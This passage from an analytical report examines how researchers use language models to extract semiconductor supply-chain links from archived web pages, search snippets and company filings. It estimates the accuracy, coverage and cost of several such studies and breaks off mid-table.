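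Even correct links can mislead when someone follows them up the chain. Intel pays FedEx for deliveries, and FedEx pays airports and Lufthansa, but that doesn't make Lufthansa a chip supplier. The German company Merck sells materials to chipmakers and also makes medicines, so many of its suppliers have nothing to do with chips. The databases don't indicate whether a supplier's supplier contributes anything to the product in question. Often they have no entry at that level. In one random sample of 2,000 companies from Bloomberg, only 628 had data on second-tier suppliers and customers.

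### Why the contracts stay secret

Comparing a database with companies' own purchasing records could settle these doubts, but Culot and colleagues explain that companies seldom give researchers access.

Companies have good commercial reasons to keep their links secret. Rivals could learn from a chip designer's contracts how much capacity it has booked and at what price, and its other suppliers could learn how badly it needs them. Some firms also hide a link because the partner's conduct would embarrass them. In the chip industry, a supplier to a sanctioned company risks losing its own access to American technology. Governments also have reasons to keep the data closed, since a rival state could use a detailed map to find weak points. Any map good enough to design an export control could also be used to plan retaliation, so Pichler and colleagues call for the strictest security standards for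 this kind of data.

Ground truth is missing partly because of secrecy, but also because companies see little beyond their direct suppliers and customers. Even if Nvidia disclosed everything it knew, gaps would remain. No one has a record of the whole network, so someone would have to assemble it from the records of thousands of companies in several countries, some of which are hostile to one another.

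### What can serve as a benchmark

Existing sources can still serve as benchmarks, meaning imperfect records that are useful to compare a map with, but treating a benchmark as the truth can produce misleading scores. In the overlap figures above, out of every 100 suppliers that either database lists, FactSet has 60 and Bloomberg has 83, with 43 in both. If a researcher graded FactSet against Bloomberg, FactSet's precision (the share of its reported links that are real) would seem to be 43 out of 60, or 72%. Its recall (the share of real links that it reports) would seem to be 43 out of 83, or 52%. Grading Bloomberg against FactSet would swap the two scores. Yet most of the supposed errors would probably be real links, because analysts took them from companies' own disclosures.

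The same caution applies when comparing web-extracted links with a commercial database, as Köse and colleagues did with S&P Capital IQ. A link's appearance in both is some evidence that it is real, but weaker evidence if both took it from the same press release. Its absence from the database is only weak evidence against it.

A filing that names both companies is better evidence for a single link, at least as of its date. But filings can't show that two companies don't trade, so they can't be used to count the links a map has missed, though they sometimes show that it has missed some. For example, a map is incomplete if it has no Nvidia customer big enough to account for 22% of revenue. National statistics allow a similar check, because most countries publish tables of money flows between industries. However, these tables divide the economy into only 50 to 500 industries, far too few to separate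 lithography machines from etching tools.

VAT records come closest to ground truth. A researcher with access to Belgium's or Hungary's records could run a web-extraction method on firms there and measure its recall by counting how many of their domestic sales it found. But the result would be weak evidence of how well the method works on Taiwanese or Chinese chip firms, which may disclose less and whose most important sales often cross borders. For those firms, the best remaining option is probably a compulsory government survey, though it would still be limited by what each company knows about firms beyond its own suppliers and customers.

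## How is a network of chip firms extracted from web pages?

Companies that keep their contracts secret still advertise some of their customers. A vacuum pump maker looks more credible if its website names a chip factory that uses its pumps. Local governments also announce industrial partnerships, and trade magazines report investments. Fukada and Mizuno (2026), in *Snippet-Driven Supply Chain Discovery with LLMs*, argue that such publicity puts many supply links on the public web even when the firms never formally report them.

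Researchers first tried to collect such statements from the news. Wichmann, Brintrup and colleagues (2019) tested whether this could work in *Extracting supply chain maps from news articles using deep neural networks*. They assembled labelled text and trained a neural network on it to recognise when one company was buying from another. *Using Natural Language Processing for the analysis of global supply chains*, from the ONS Data Science Campus, describes how Britain's statistics office later tried newer networks on sentences from Reuters and BBC Monitoring.

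Large language models removed the need for labelled examples because they can follow written instructions. Köse and colleagues used one to read chip firms' own websites. They chose these websites because they thought news reports and similar sources mostly cover prominent companies.

### Finding the firms

Köse and colleagues needed a list of chip firms before they could look for links. They started with Orbis, a commercial database that gives each of its more than 460 million companies an industry code. They looked up companies from two existing directories of chip suppliers, one of them the Emerging Technology Observatory's, and noted every code that appeared at least ten times. More than 800,000 companies in Orbis had one of those codes, but most had nothing to do with chips. The researchers kept only those whose description contained "semiconductor", "wafer", "lithography", "integrated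 circuit" or "photomask", which left 21,245 candidates.

This crude word test would miss a gallium refinery that Orbis described only as an aluminium producer. It would also miss a cloud company that buys huge numbers of accelerators, unless the company's description included one of the five terms. Because the network records links only between firms on the list, it probably covers raw materials and data centres, the two ends of the supply chain, least well.

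Of the candidates, 8,538 had their own website. Some of the others presumably shared a parent company's site, so not all of this drop is lost information.

Köse and colleagues took the web pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive, using two snapshots a year from 2015 to 2025. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the archive is a sample of the web and usually holds a randomly selected subset of a site's pages. Its crawler also favours addresses that are central in the web's network of hyperlinks, and the Mozilla Foundation (2024) describes its coverage as strongly skewed towards English. A small toolmaker's site might therefore appear in one snapshot and be missing from the next, which would look as if the company had lost all its partners.

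To avoid such false changes, Köse and colleagues kept only sites with stable coverage. They recorded the years in which each site appeared in the archive, and kept it if it met any one of these conditions:

- It appeared in at least three consecutive years.
- It appeared in more than four years in total.
- It was never absent for three consecutive years.

Only 2,015 sites passed. A company whose site first entered the archive in 2024 fails all three conditions, even if it supplies many chip factories. This is a serious drawback for regulators watching for new suppliers that could weaken a control point.

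The researchers tested this filter by admitting every site that had appeared in at least two different years. The number of sites rose by 84% to 3,699, but the number of hyperlink connections between them rose only 11.6%, from 16,225 to 18,110. They concluded that the stricter list captures most of the structure. That seems right for the network as a whole, but the stricter list could still miss chokepoints. The only maker of an obscure part might well have just one or two connections, and those could be among the 1,885 that the stricter list leaves out.

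### Choosing the pages

The archive held about 170 million pages from semiconductor firms. Software removed menus, scripts and repeated layout, and discarded pages from user forums. It then applied the most important filter, keeping only pages that linked to the website of another firm on the list.

This rule reduces the number of pages and also determines which question to ask about each one. The 2,015 sites form about two million possible pairs, too many to ask about on every page. A hyperlink from one firm's page to another firm's site narrows the question to those two firms.

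Some companies link to the same partner at the bottom of every page, so Köse and colleagues limited the number of pages they kept for any one pair of companies. They also merged each company's regional and older websites into one firm, which prevents double counting but loses detail. Samsung uses one web domain worldwide, so it appears as a single firm even though it makes memory, runs a foundry and sells phones. An official who saw a link from a toolmaker to Samsung could not tell which of those businesses, or which country's subsidiary, was the buyer.

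The last filter kept only pages that contained at least one of 15 trade terms, including "supply", "manufacture", "purchase", "partner" and "joint venture". Nearly all the pages left after the earlier filters had one, so this filter removed almost none, and the selection of pages depends mostly on hyperlinks.

About 200,000 pages were left, roughly one in 850. The number of firms fell in stages:

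| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Orbis companies with a relevant industry code | More than 800,000 companies |
| Description contains one of five chip terms | 21,245 companies |
| Company has its own website | 8,538 websites |
| Website has stable coverage in the archive | 2,015 websites |
| Website has a hyperlink to or from another on the list | 1,795 websites |
| Language model found at least one business relation | Over 1,300 firms |

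The final figure covers the whole period. In 2024, the main connected part of the network had nearly 820 firms and 3,856 links, counting each kind of link separately. Fewer than half were supply links, and the rest were partnership and ownership links.

### What the model had to decide

Köse and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model that OpenAI released in 2024. For each page, they gave it the web domain of the firm that owned the page, the domain of the firm the page linked to, and the cleaned text. The model had to return one of six digits:

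| Answer | Relation between the page's owner and the other firm |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, or the text is not clear enough |
| 1 | The page's owner supplies the other firm |
| 2 | The other firm supplies the page's owner |
| 3 | They are partners, with no clear seller or buyer |
| 4 | The page's owner owns or has acquired the other firm |
| 5 | The other firm owns or has acquired the page's owner |

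Köse and colleagues instructed the model to consider both directions equally and to return 0 when unsure. They chose this cautious rule to avoid false links, even though it misses some real ones. On a hand-checked sample, precision was 0.88 and recall was 0.70.

A single digit doesn't record the product, the quantity, the date of the deal or the sentence the model's answer was based on. If the network shows an American toolmaker supplying a Chinese foundry, an official would have to check the original page to find out whether the product was an etching machine or a spare part. The model also gives only one answer for each pair of firms on a page, so it takes at least two pages to record that one firm both owns and supplies another.

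Customer logos may cause a different problem. Many companies display a row of logos under a heading such as "Our customers", and each logo may link to that customer's site. Such a page would pass the hyperlink filter, but text extraction would remove the images, so the model might receive the heading without any names. Because its instructions include the statement that the other firm "is mentioned", the model might correctly label that firm a customer from the heading alone, or it might return 0.

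### One page from start to finish

Suppose that two invented companies, Aldermoor in Germany and Corvane in the United States, make vacuum valves and etching machines respectively. Their descriptions in Orbis both contain the word "semiconductor", and Common Crawl has saved pages from both companies' websites every year since 2017.

In early 2021 the crawler saves a page from Aldermoor's site. The page has two sentences under its menu: "We manufacture the valves in Corvane's newest etching machines. Meet us at the Munich trade fair." Corvane's name is hyperlinked to its Korean site, and the trade fair's name to the organiser's.

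1. The software removes the menu and keeps the two sentences.
2. It finds the two hyperlinks. The organiser isn't on the list of chip firms, so the software ignores that one.
3. It treats Corvane's Korean site as part of Corvane, which gives the pair Aldermoor and Corvane.
4. It finds the word "manufacture", so the page passes the trade-word test.
5. The model reads the text and returns 1. The network for 2021 gains a supply link from Aldermoor to Corvane.

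If the page said instead that the two companies were developing a valve together, the model should return 3. If it said that Corvane had bought Aldermoor, the model should return 5. If it mentioned only that they had neighbouring stands at the fair, the model should return 0. A page on Corvane's site about the valves it buys from Aldermoor should get a 2, which records the same supply link from the buyer's side.

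Each link is dated to the year of the snapshot. If Corvane had stopped buying the valves in 2019 and Aldermoor had not updated the page, the link would still appear in 2021. Köse and colleagues acknowledge that a snapshot can reflect relationships that began long before it.

Now suppose the page had a third sentence, "We also supply Brennick", with no hyperlink. Even if Brennick is on the list of chip firms, this supply link would not be added to the network. The sentence is in the model's input, but the model is asked only about Corvane.

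The procedure can miss real supply links in the same way. In June 2022, SK hynix (2022) announced that it had begun mass production of HBM3, then the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, and would supply it to Nvidia for the H100 accelerator. This is one of the most important supply links in AI hardware, and both companies appear in the announcement's title. But the only web address in its opening is SK hynix's own. If the company's website carried the text in that form, without a hyperlink to Nvidia's site, the filter would remove the page before it reached the model. KED Global, a Korean business news outlet, also reported the deal, but the procedure doesn't use news sites.

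Another page could still supply the missing link. A 2026 Nvidia press release about its work with SK hynix lists the memory maker's web addresses, so it could pass the filter if those addresses are hyperlinks. But it describes the companies as codeveloping the next generation of memory. Unless the text also made clear who was selling to whom, the model should return 3, and the network would record a partnership instead of a sale. A regulator counting Nvidia's memory suppliers would then miss SK hynix.

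Replacing GPT-4o-mini with one of the far stronger models available in late 2026 should reduce mistakes on the pages the model reads, but it would not recover pages that the filters have already removed.

### The missing foundry

The archive also lacked TSMC's website. Website owners can tell Common Crawl not to crawl their sites, but Köse and colleagues found no explicit exclusion of TSMC and attributed the absence to technical problems with the crawling. They collected the press releases and news pages from TSMC's website themselves.

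That was a reasonable fix, because a map of the chip industry without TSMC's own account of its business would be of little use. But TSMC's links come from announcements, while other firms' links can come from any page the archive happened to save, including product pages and customer lists. This makes it harder to compare TSMC's link count with another firm's.

Anyone who knows the industry would see that TSMC was missing, but if the same technical problem had removed the only maker of a specialised chemical, the error would probably have gone unnoticed. That possibility is more worrying than the missing TSMC entry, because finding such companies is one of the main reasons to build a map.

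### What it cost

Using the model to read the pages cost about $130 for all the snapshots, or about $1 for every 1,500 pages. At that rate, reading all 170 million pages once would have cost about $110,000. The hyperlink filter avoided most of that expense, although a government might consider $110,000 a small price for a more complete map.

The $130 leaves out most of the expense. In *Cost-Effective Big Data Orchestration Using Dagster*, Picatto, Heiler and Klimek (2024), who also co-wrote the network study, describe the software that extracts the pages and hyperlinks from the archive. They processed the same batch of archive data three times on different combinations of two commercial cloud platforms, and paid between $417 and $785 for each run. Extracting the text and hyperlinks from the companies' pages accounted for at least 95% of that. If each of the 22 snapshots cost about the same,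 the total would be roughly $9,000 to $17,000. The researchers also needed a licence for Orbis, so another team could not reproduce the list of firms from free data alone.

Even so, the procedure takes few enough resources to repeat every year. Şeyda Köse told INET Oxford that the method should work in principle for any industry whose firms disclose their relationships online. Most of the procedure would stay the same, but the industry codes and the five chip terms would have to change.

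### Reading search results instead of pages

Fukada and Mizuno used snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows under each result, instead of downloading pages. Their list covered 130,685 Chinese companies in all industries. Of these, 4,509 were traded on the Shanghai or Shenzhen stock exchanges, and the rest were unlisted companies with revenue above $130 million.

For each company, the researchers ran five Google searches in Chinese, combining its name with phrases such as "major suppliers" and "key customers", and took the first ten results of each. The language model Qwen3-Next then read the snippets and listed every business partner it found, with the type of relation, the product, and the numbers of the supporting snippets. The two firms' websites don't need to link to each other. If a snippet contained the title of SK hynix's announcement, a model working this way could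 record the sale to Nvidia.

Snippets save money but lose most of the information. In a trial with 100 listed companies, Fukada and Mizuno compared the snippets with the full text of the same search results, using thirty results per search:

| | Snippets | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Different relations found | 3,488 | 69,024 |
| Text the model read, in tokens (word fragments) | 1.9 million | 489 million |
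| Tokens read per relation | 558 | 7,079 |

The paper reports token use but does not convert it into dollars. At the trial's rate, processing the full text for all 130,685 companies would have taken about 640 billion tokens, compared with 2.5 billion for the snippets. About a third of the pages also yielded nothing usable when fetched.

The finished network had 522,920 firms and 722,115 links. It is far larger than the chip network, but it covers industries from property to pharmaceuticals, and chip firms are only part of it. Some of its size is also artificial, because the software matches company names by spelling and lists of known aliases. Fukada and Mizuno warn that translations, abbreviations and subsidiaries can make one company appear as several.

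This design does capture some companies that formal records miss. Huawei, which is not subject to the reporting rules for listed companies, had 1,610 links, the most of any firm in the network.

Each link keeps the address of its source and a grade for the type of website, so an official can check a link or discard whole classes of sources, which is harder with a single digit. Removing general media and unidentified websites cuts the network to 273,332 links. Only 4,957 links, less than 1% of the unfiltered network, came from sites that the software recognised as belonging to one of the two firms. This suggests that the approach of Köse and colleagues, which uses only company websites, leaves out a great deal. The true share is probably higher, though, because the software recognises a company's site by comparing its address with the company's name, and many Chinese firms' addresses don't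 resemble their names.

### Searching where the map is thin

Both methods start from a fixed list of companies, so neither deliberately searches for unknown firms, though new names can still turn up in the snippets as partners. *Coverage-Aware Web Crawling* (Qi, Qi and Wagh, 2026) uses the gaps in a map to decide where to look next for unknown makers of chip equipment.

The extraction began with 48 hand-picked web addresses, including industry directories and the sites of large toolmakers. GPT-4o-mini read each page and extracted companies, products, sectors and locations, and the relations between them. The software then looked for places where the map seemed too sparse, such as a type of equipment with unusually few makers, and searched industry directories to fill each gap. It repeated this for five rounds. In one case, it flagged that few companies were linked to "vacuum systems", and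 the following rounds found Edwards Vacuum and Leybold Vacuum, neither of which was on the original list.

The experiment used 144 pages, took about 22 minutes on a laptop and cost about $0.04 in model fees. It produced 542 relations and 664 entries, 127 of which were companies. Nearly all the relations connected a company to a product, a sector or a place. Only 33 were partnerships between companies, and two were supply links.

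This is partly because Qi and colleagues told the model to record a supply link only when the text named both companies, and to treat "Company X supplies Product Y" as a fact about a product. They also concluded that public pages seldom name both sides of a sale. The larger study, by Köse and colleagues, is consistent with that conclusion. It found 3,407 different supply links in about 200,000 pages, or 1.7 per hundred pages, compared with 1.4 per hundred for Qi and colleagues. The comparison is rough, because Qi and colleagues found only two links and the larger study counted each link once, even if several pages repeated it. Still, a map of supply links seems to need a very large number of pages.

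The software also tried to predict missing supply links from the pattern of existing ones. Later rounds confirmed none of its 60 predictions. It had at most two examples to learn from, so it had little chance of predicting links correctly. This design is better suited to listing firms than to finding links between them, and a regulator could use it to extend the Orbis list before running the larger procedure.

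### Reading filings and earnings calls

Company filings are more formal than web pages, and false statements in them can get a company into legal trouble. *Supply chain mapping through retrieval-augmented generation* (Jackson, Saénz and colleagues, 2025) extracted links from annual reports to the American securities regulator and from earnings calls, in which managers answer investors' questions. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives only those to the language model.

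A map of the supply chains of three large contract manufacturers, Foxconn, Flex and Jabil, has 4,644 points and 8,341 links between suppliers and customers. It complements a map centred on chipmaking and also covers suppliers' suppliers.

*LLM Latent Edge Measurement* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) uses a language model to identify customers, which company filings often leave unnamed. The study covers 42 large companies from the Nasdaq-100 stock index, including Nvidia, Micron, ASML and Lam Research. Several copies of Anthropic's Claude read the companies' latest annual reports and recorded each relation with a supporting quotation. When a report didn't name a partner, Claude could infer who it was but had to mark the answer as an inference. For example, Micron reported that one customer accounted for 17% of its revenue. Claude inferred that this was Nvidia, and later disclosures confirmed it.

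The readers produced 547 records, of which 234 named the partner and 148 relied on inference. Another 155 described only a category, such as "uranium suppliers", and Yang and Zhang had to drop them.

They also asked two further copies of Claude to list business relations from memory, without any documents. This fills some large gaps. The filings named almost no equipment suppliers, for example, although Micron really does buy from Lam Research. But the method of combining the evidence gives memory a lot of influence. It starts from the assumption that any two firms have a 2% chance of being related, and adjusts that chance for each piece of evidence:

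logit(p) = logit(0.02) + Σ wₐ × [logit(pₐ) − logit(0.02)]

Here p is the combined probability, pₐ is one reader's confidence, wₐ is that reader's weight, and logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x). A filing that names the partner has a weight of 1, an inference from a filing 0.6, and each copy working from memory 0.5. If only one copy recalls a relation, with 90% confidence, the combined probability is 30%. If both do, it is 90%, the same as for a filing that names the partner.

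The formula counts the two memories as separate evidence, but both come from the same model. Yang and Zhang told one copy to be more sceptical, which helps a little, but if the model's training data contained a false report, both copies could repeat it. A regulator also could not check such a link against a document, and it would be a weak basis for refusing an export licence.

The final network had 149 connections among the 42 companies. Many are not supply links, because the study was for investors, who also care about competitors. Two of the ten strongest connections are between rivals, one joining AMD with Intel and the other Cadence with Synopsys.

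| Study | Material | Starting point | Size of result | Cost of the model's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köse and colleagues | Archived company web pages | 21,245 chip firms | Over 1,300 firms; 3,856 links in 2024 | About $130 |
| Fukada and Mizuno | Search-result snippets | 130,685 Chinese firms | 522,920 firms; 722,115 links | 558 tokens per relation in a trial |
| Qi and colleagues | Web pages found in five rounds | 48 web addresses | 127 companies; 35 links between companies | About $0.04 |
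| Jackson and colleagues | Filings and earnings calls | Three contract manufacturers | 4,644 points; 8,341 links | – |
| Yang and Zhang | Annual reports and the model's memory | 42 listed companies | 149 connections | – |

These methods could be combined. Gap-guided searching could add obscure companies to the list, and snippets could find pairs of firms that no hyperlink connects. A model could then read the full pages for only those pairs. Fukada and Mizuno suggest something similar, describing snippets as a first pass for finding where the full text is worth reading.

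## Are the extracted links correct?

To check their extraction, Köse and colleagues sampled 100 of the pages GPT-4o-mini had processed and had several people judge whether each described a business relation between the two firms in question. By the judges' assessment, about 88% of the relations the model extracted were on the page (precision 0.884), and it extracted about 70% of the relations that were there (recall 0.704).

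The paper also gives an accuracy of 0.790, and only one set of counts for 100 pages fits all three scores:

| | People found a relation | People found none |
|---|---|---|
| Model reported a relation | 38 | 5 |
| Model reported none | 16 | 41 |

The precision figure is therefore based on 43 pages (38 ÷ 43) and the recall figure on 54 (38 ÷ 54). The paper gives no margins of error, but they can be calculated from these counts. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives a 95% interval of 0.76 to 0.95 for precision and 0.57 to 0.81 for recall. The share of reported links that are false could therefore be as low as one in 20 or as high as one in four. Checking about 440 reported links instead of 43 would reduce the margin of error for precision to three percentage points, and that is a modest amount of reading for a government office.

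The model also had to identify the type and direction of each relation it found. Köse and colleagues report a precision of 0.918 for this step and conclude that classifying a link is easier than detecting one. But their test seems to have left out the five pages with false links, because its accuracy of 0.648 matches 35 correct answers on the 54 pages where people found a relation. With the five pages included, the model reported a link on 43 pages and got the link, its type and its direction right on 35 of them, or 81% (95% interval 67% to 90%). A regulator counting a firm's suppliers should use this lower figure, because an error in direction turns a customer into a supplier.

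All these scores measure whether the page supports the link, which is easier to establish than whether the link is real. A page can be years out of date, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* warns that press releases can overstate relationships. The human judgements are also imperfect. Köse and colleagues say most of the remaining errors came from ambiguous text on which the annotators also disagreed, but don't say how often that happened.

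### How the sample was balanced

Köse and colleagues balanced their 100-page sample so that pages with "no identified relationships" would not dominate it. This is a sensible way to get enough positive cases, but because of it, one of the two main scores probably doesn't apply to the full set of about 200,000 pages. Which score that is depends on whether they balanced by the model's answers or by the true answers.

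Suppose the sample was chosen using the model's answers, and the model reported a relation on 10% of all 200,000 pages (the real share is unknown). In the sample, 38 of the 43 pages with a reported relation were right, so about 17,700 of the 20,000 such pages overall would be right. The model reported nothing on the other 180,000 pages, but 16 of 57 such pages in the sample did contain a relation, so it would have missed about 50,500. Precision would still be 88%, but recall would fall to 17,700 out of 68,200, or 26%.

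Now suppose they used the true answers, and that 10% of all pages really contain a relation. The model finds 38 in 54 of those 20,000 pages, or about 14,100. It also wrongly reports a relation on 5 in 46 of the other 180,000 pages, or about 19,600. Recall is still 70%, but precision falls to 42% (14,100 out of 33,700).

The distortion shrinks as relations become more common:

| Share of pages with a relation (reported or real) | If balanced by the model's answers | If balanced by the true answers |
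|---|---|---|
| 10% | Precision 88%, recall 26% | Precision 42%, recall 70% |
| 30% | Precision 88%, recall 57% | Precision 74%, recall 70% |

The first reading is more likely, because people annotated the pages only after the selection, when the true answers were not yet available. The precision then holds for the whole set of pages, but the recall is probably too high. This outcome is better for an official who wants to rely on the links in the map than for one who wants to rely on a link's absence. Anyone could correct the recall if the researchers published the share of pages on which the model reported a relation.

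### From pages to links, and from links to paths

The hand check measured accuracy per page, but a regulator would use the links themselves, and several pages can report the same link. Suppose 100 pages each report a link, 88 of them correctly. If every true link appears on four pages and every false one on a single page, those pages produce 22 true links and 12 false ones, so precision is 88% per page but only 65% per link. Recall, however, can be higher per link than per page. A model with a 70% chance of spotting a link on any one page would have a 99% chance of spotting it at least once in four pages, if its mistakes were independent.

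In practice, scoring per page or per link may make little difference. Duran, Tobler and Vallières (2026), in *Every Edge Needs a Quote*, extracted links between healthcare software products and the hospitals that use them, and scored them both ways. Precision was 0.94 per page and 0.92 per link, and recall was 0.71 and 0.74, even though some claims were repeated so often that one sentence about a hospital group appeared on 179 pages. Köse and colleagues limited the number of pages for each pair of firms, which should also keep the difference small, but they don't report a score per link.

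The 2024 network has 3,856 links, or 3,340 if multiple links in the same direction between the same two firms are counted as one. Some of the roughly 500 extra links must be real, since an owner can also be a supplier. Others could come from the model labelling the same relationship differently on two pages.

Errors matter more when an official follows a chain of links, such as from Zeiss to ASML to TSMC to Nvidia. If each link has an independent 88.4% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 69% (0.884³). The margin of error also grows, with the 95% interval for a single link becoming about 43% to 86% for the whole path. If the kind and direction of each link must also be right, the 69% estimate falls to 54%.

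Missing links compound in the same way. With a recall of 0.704, the map would contain all three links only 35% of the time, even if the model had been given suitable pages for all three.

Treating errors as independent is a simplification. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stress in *Helicase*, a system that investigates supply chains in many steps, that uncertainties in this kind of work interact and accumulate. For example, software that confuses two companies with similar names can get every link of both companies wrong. For a path of three links, though, the chance that the path is right can only range from 65%, if errors never occur together, to 88%, if they always do.

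A bigger problem is that officials will check surprising paths, such as one that puts an American toolmaker two steps from a banned Chinese factory, rather than a random sample. A false link can make a path surprising, so the paths they check are probably wrong more often than average.

### Comparison with S&P Capital IQ

Köse and colleagues also compared their supply links with those in S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database. Among the 493 firms in both sources, the web-extracted network has 1,692 supply links and S&P has 3,031. Only 380 links appear in both with the same direction, which is 22% of the web links.

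Some of that overlap would occur by chance, because both sources give big companies many partners. To estimate how much, the researchers used the configuration model. It keeps each firm's number of suppliers and customers in each dataset, and shuffles who is linked to whom. After shuffling, the probability of a link from firm i to firm j is roughly

P = (customers of i × suppliers of j) ÷ total links

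If firm i has 30 customers and firm j has 20 suppliers in the S&P data, the chance of a link between them after shuffling is 30 × 20 ÷ 3,031, or 20%. If the numbers in the web network are 20 and 15, the chance there is 20 × 15 ÷ 1,692, or 18%. The chance that both datasets contain the link is then 3.5%. Adding up this probability for every pair of firms gives an expected overlap of 165 links, and the real overlap is 2.3 times as large. This baseline is more demanding than placing links between the 493 firms completely at random, which would give an expected overlap of only about 21.

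The web links clearly contain real information, then, but the overlap with S&P is weak evidence of how many are right, because nobody knows what share of the right ones S&P contains. Assuming false links match S&P at the chance rate, about 10%, the overlap would be 380 if 88% of the web links were right and S&P contained 24% of the right ones. It would also be 380 if only half were right and S&P contained 35% of those.

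Köse and colleagues treat the 1,312 web links missing from S&P as new knowledge, and many probably are. If the precision from the hand check applied to links, and all the matched links were right, about 85% of the unmatched links would be right and about 200 would be false. But this estimate depends on the hand check. Reading the pages behind a sample of the unmatched links would test them directly.

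Duran and colleagues did something similar for hospital software. Their system found 803 pairs of products and partners that a professionally curated list lacked, and for 716 of them (89%), at least one page stated the relation. That supports the optimistic reading, but software vendors may be keener to name their customers than chip suppliers are, and language models made most of the judgements.

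The matched links are also weaker evidence than they look, because S&P's staff and GPT-4o-mini may have used the same announcement. In that case, the match shows that both extracted the same link from it, but not that the deal went ahead.

Agreement also varies with how well connected the firms are. The researchers separated a core of 125 firms, each with at least ten links to others in the core, from a periphery of 368:

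| Firms joined by the link | Web links | Also in S&P | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the core | 552 | 221 (40%) | 138 |
| One in each | 790 | 119 (15%) | 31 |
| Both in the periphery | 350 | 40 (11%) | 14 |

The overlap is greater than chance would produce in every group, so famous companies alone don't explain it. But only one in nine links in the periphery appears in the S&P database, and the periphery is where an obscure sole supplier would most likely be. S&P covers small and private firms poorly, so the low share may reflect gaps in the database rather than errors in the map.

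A looser comparison suggests a problem with the web network's link labels. When Köse and colleagues ignored direction and counted all three kinds of web link, 682 pairs of firms matched. The S&P data they used covered only supply links. So for at least 300 pairs that S&P records as supplier and customer, the web network has only a partnership, an ownership link or a sale in the opposite direction. Some of these firms are also partners. But a regulator who counted only the map's supply links would miss all these suppliers, just as they could miss the link from SK hynix to Nvidia if it were recorded as a partnership.

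### Comparison with trade statistics

In another check, Köse and colleagues added up the links by country and compared the totals with international trade between 2015 and 2022. The correlation (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none) was 0.64 with the OECD's tables of trade between industries and 0.61 with BACI, a database of trade by product. When they compared ranks instead of amounts, the correlations were 0.68 and 0.70, respectively.

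To assign links to countries, they split each one among the places where the two firms earn their revenue. The weight that a link between firms u and v adds to a pair of countries is

w = log(1 + Rᵤ × Rᵥ) × sᵤ × sᵥ

where R is a firm's total revenue and s is the share of it earned in the country concerned. Take a supplier that earns 70% of its revenue in the United States and 30% in Taiwan, and a buyer that earns half in the United States and half in China. The link counts 35% as trade from the United States to China, 15% as trade from Taiwan to the United States, and 15% as trade from Taiwan to China. The remaining 35% is domestic American trade, which the comparison leaves out.

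Taking the logarithm of total revenue limits its effect on a link's weight. With revenues in dollars, a link between two $100 billion companies weighs only 1.4 times as much as a link between two $100 million companies. The revenue shares are a bigger concern because they spread every link, true or false, over the countries where chip firms do most of their business, and those countries trade heavily with each other anyway. Countries with many chip firms will also have many links and a lot of trade, whichever firms the links join.

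Random links would therefore probably correlate with trade too, perhaps strongly. Shuffling the links and repeating the comparison would show how strongly, but the researchers report this kind of test only for S&P. Two of the three OECD industries they used are electrical equipment and general machinery, which are much broader than chips. They call the exercise a "soft validation", which seems right, because it would have exposed a badly distorted map but can't be used to distinguish a good map from a mediocre one.

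### Results from other studies

Qi and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini on pages about the chip industry, where its results for partnerships were much worse. Of the 20 partnerships they sampled, nine were correct, eight were wrong and three were ambiguous. Precision was therefore 53% excluding the ambiguous cases, or 45% counting them as errors. The model tended to infer a partnership when two names appeared on the same page, for example when a company's employee spoke at an industry event. Both of the supply links it found were correct, but two links are too few to support a conclusion.

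The 53% is uncertain because it comes from so few cases (the 95% interval is about 31% to 74%) and because a language model did the grading. Even so, it is far below 88%. The task may explain much of the gap, since Qi and colleagues asked for everything on a page at once rather than about a single pair of firms. But Köse and colleagues don't report precision for each kind of link, so their partnership links could also be less reliable than their supply links.

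Köse and colleagues cite a precision of around 0.83 and a recall below 0.20 for the map that Jackson and colleagues built from filings and earnings calls. They present their own recall of 0.70 as a large improvement. The comparison is shaky because recall depends heavily on what a study counts as the full set of links. Duran and colleagues measured a recall of 0.71 against the correct relations that their software had proposed from the pages, but 0.41 against the curated list. Their precision fell from 0.94 to 0.34, largely because the list was incomplete.

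The largest map has no precision figure. Fukada and Mizuno say that their grades for types of website are not estimates of precision. The data appear to contain some errors, because when they ranked the best-connected firms using only links from companies' own sites, they had to exclude entries that were generic terms or not firms.

### Do newer models extract links more accurately?

No study has yet run old and new models on the same chip firms' pages, but several from 2026 give an indication.

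The most encouraging result comes from *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, which used GPT-5.6 Luna to read mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. The researchers compared 50 random relations with their sources. They could not check four, in some cases because the page no longer existed. Of the other 46, 45 (98%, with a 95% interval of 89% to over 99%) were correct on every point checked, and one listed an established deal as proposed. The check covered the article's title, both names, the kind of relation and its status. It did not cover direction, which a supply map needs, or measure how many relations the model missed.

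Duran and colleagues told GPT-6 Luna to propose a relation even when the wording was ambiguous, and 4,813 of its 6,428 proposals (75%) were correct. They then used software to check that each supporting quotation was on the page, and took a vote across five separate calls to the model on whether the text supported the relation. These checks raised precision to 94% but also rejected 29% of the correct proposals.

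The benchmark behind these scores has weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger class of model than Luna, drafted the verdicts, and Claude Opus 5 reviewed them and reversed 14%. One of the researchers read only some of them. Relations that the model never proposed don't count as misses, so the recall of 0.71 is probably too high.

Newer models can also be inconsistent. Duran and colleagues ran the same extraction three times on one page and got 1, 39 and 2 relations. Different models also disagree with each other. *FinGREAT* (2026) compared models reading the same 300 company filings. Claude picked out 14,802 passages as evidence for links in a predefined graph, and the open-weight model Nemotron 3 Super picked out 8,742. They had only 5,165 in common, and gave the same label to 61% of those. GPT-6 and Nemotron agreed even less. Switching models could therefore change a map noticeably, and an official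 comparing this year's map with last year's might mistake the difference for a change in the industry.

Confidence scores can help users find the errors that remain. Yang and Zhang gave each link in their network of 42 large companies a weight based on its evidence and its economic importance. They told a separate AI agent with web access to try to refute 30 of the links. It confirmed 23, found four plausible and refuted three. The refuted links were all among the five with the lowest weights, and two of them had no direct evidence, only suppliers or customers that the linked firms shared. The network of Köse and colleagues has no such weights, so users can't tell which of its links are weakest.

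Duran and colleagues built a similar score from the votes of their five model calls. It lets a user choose between a larger map and a more reliable one:

| Precision required | Share of correct relations kept |
|---|---|
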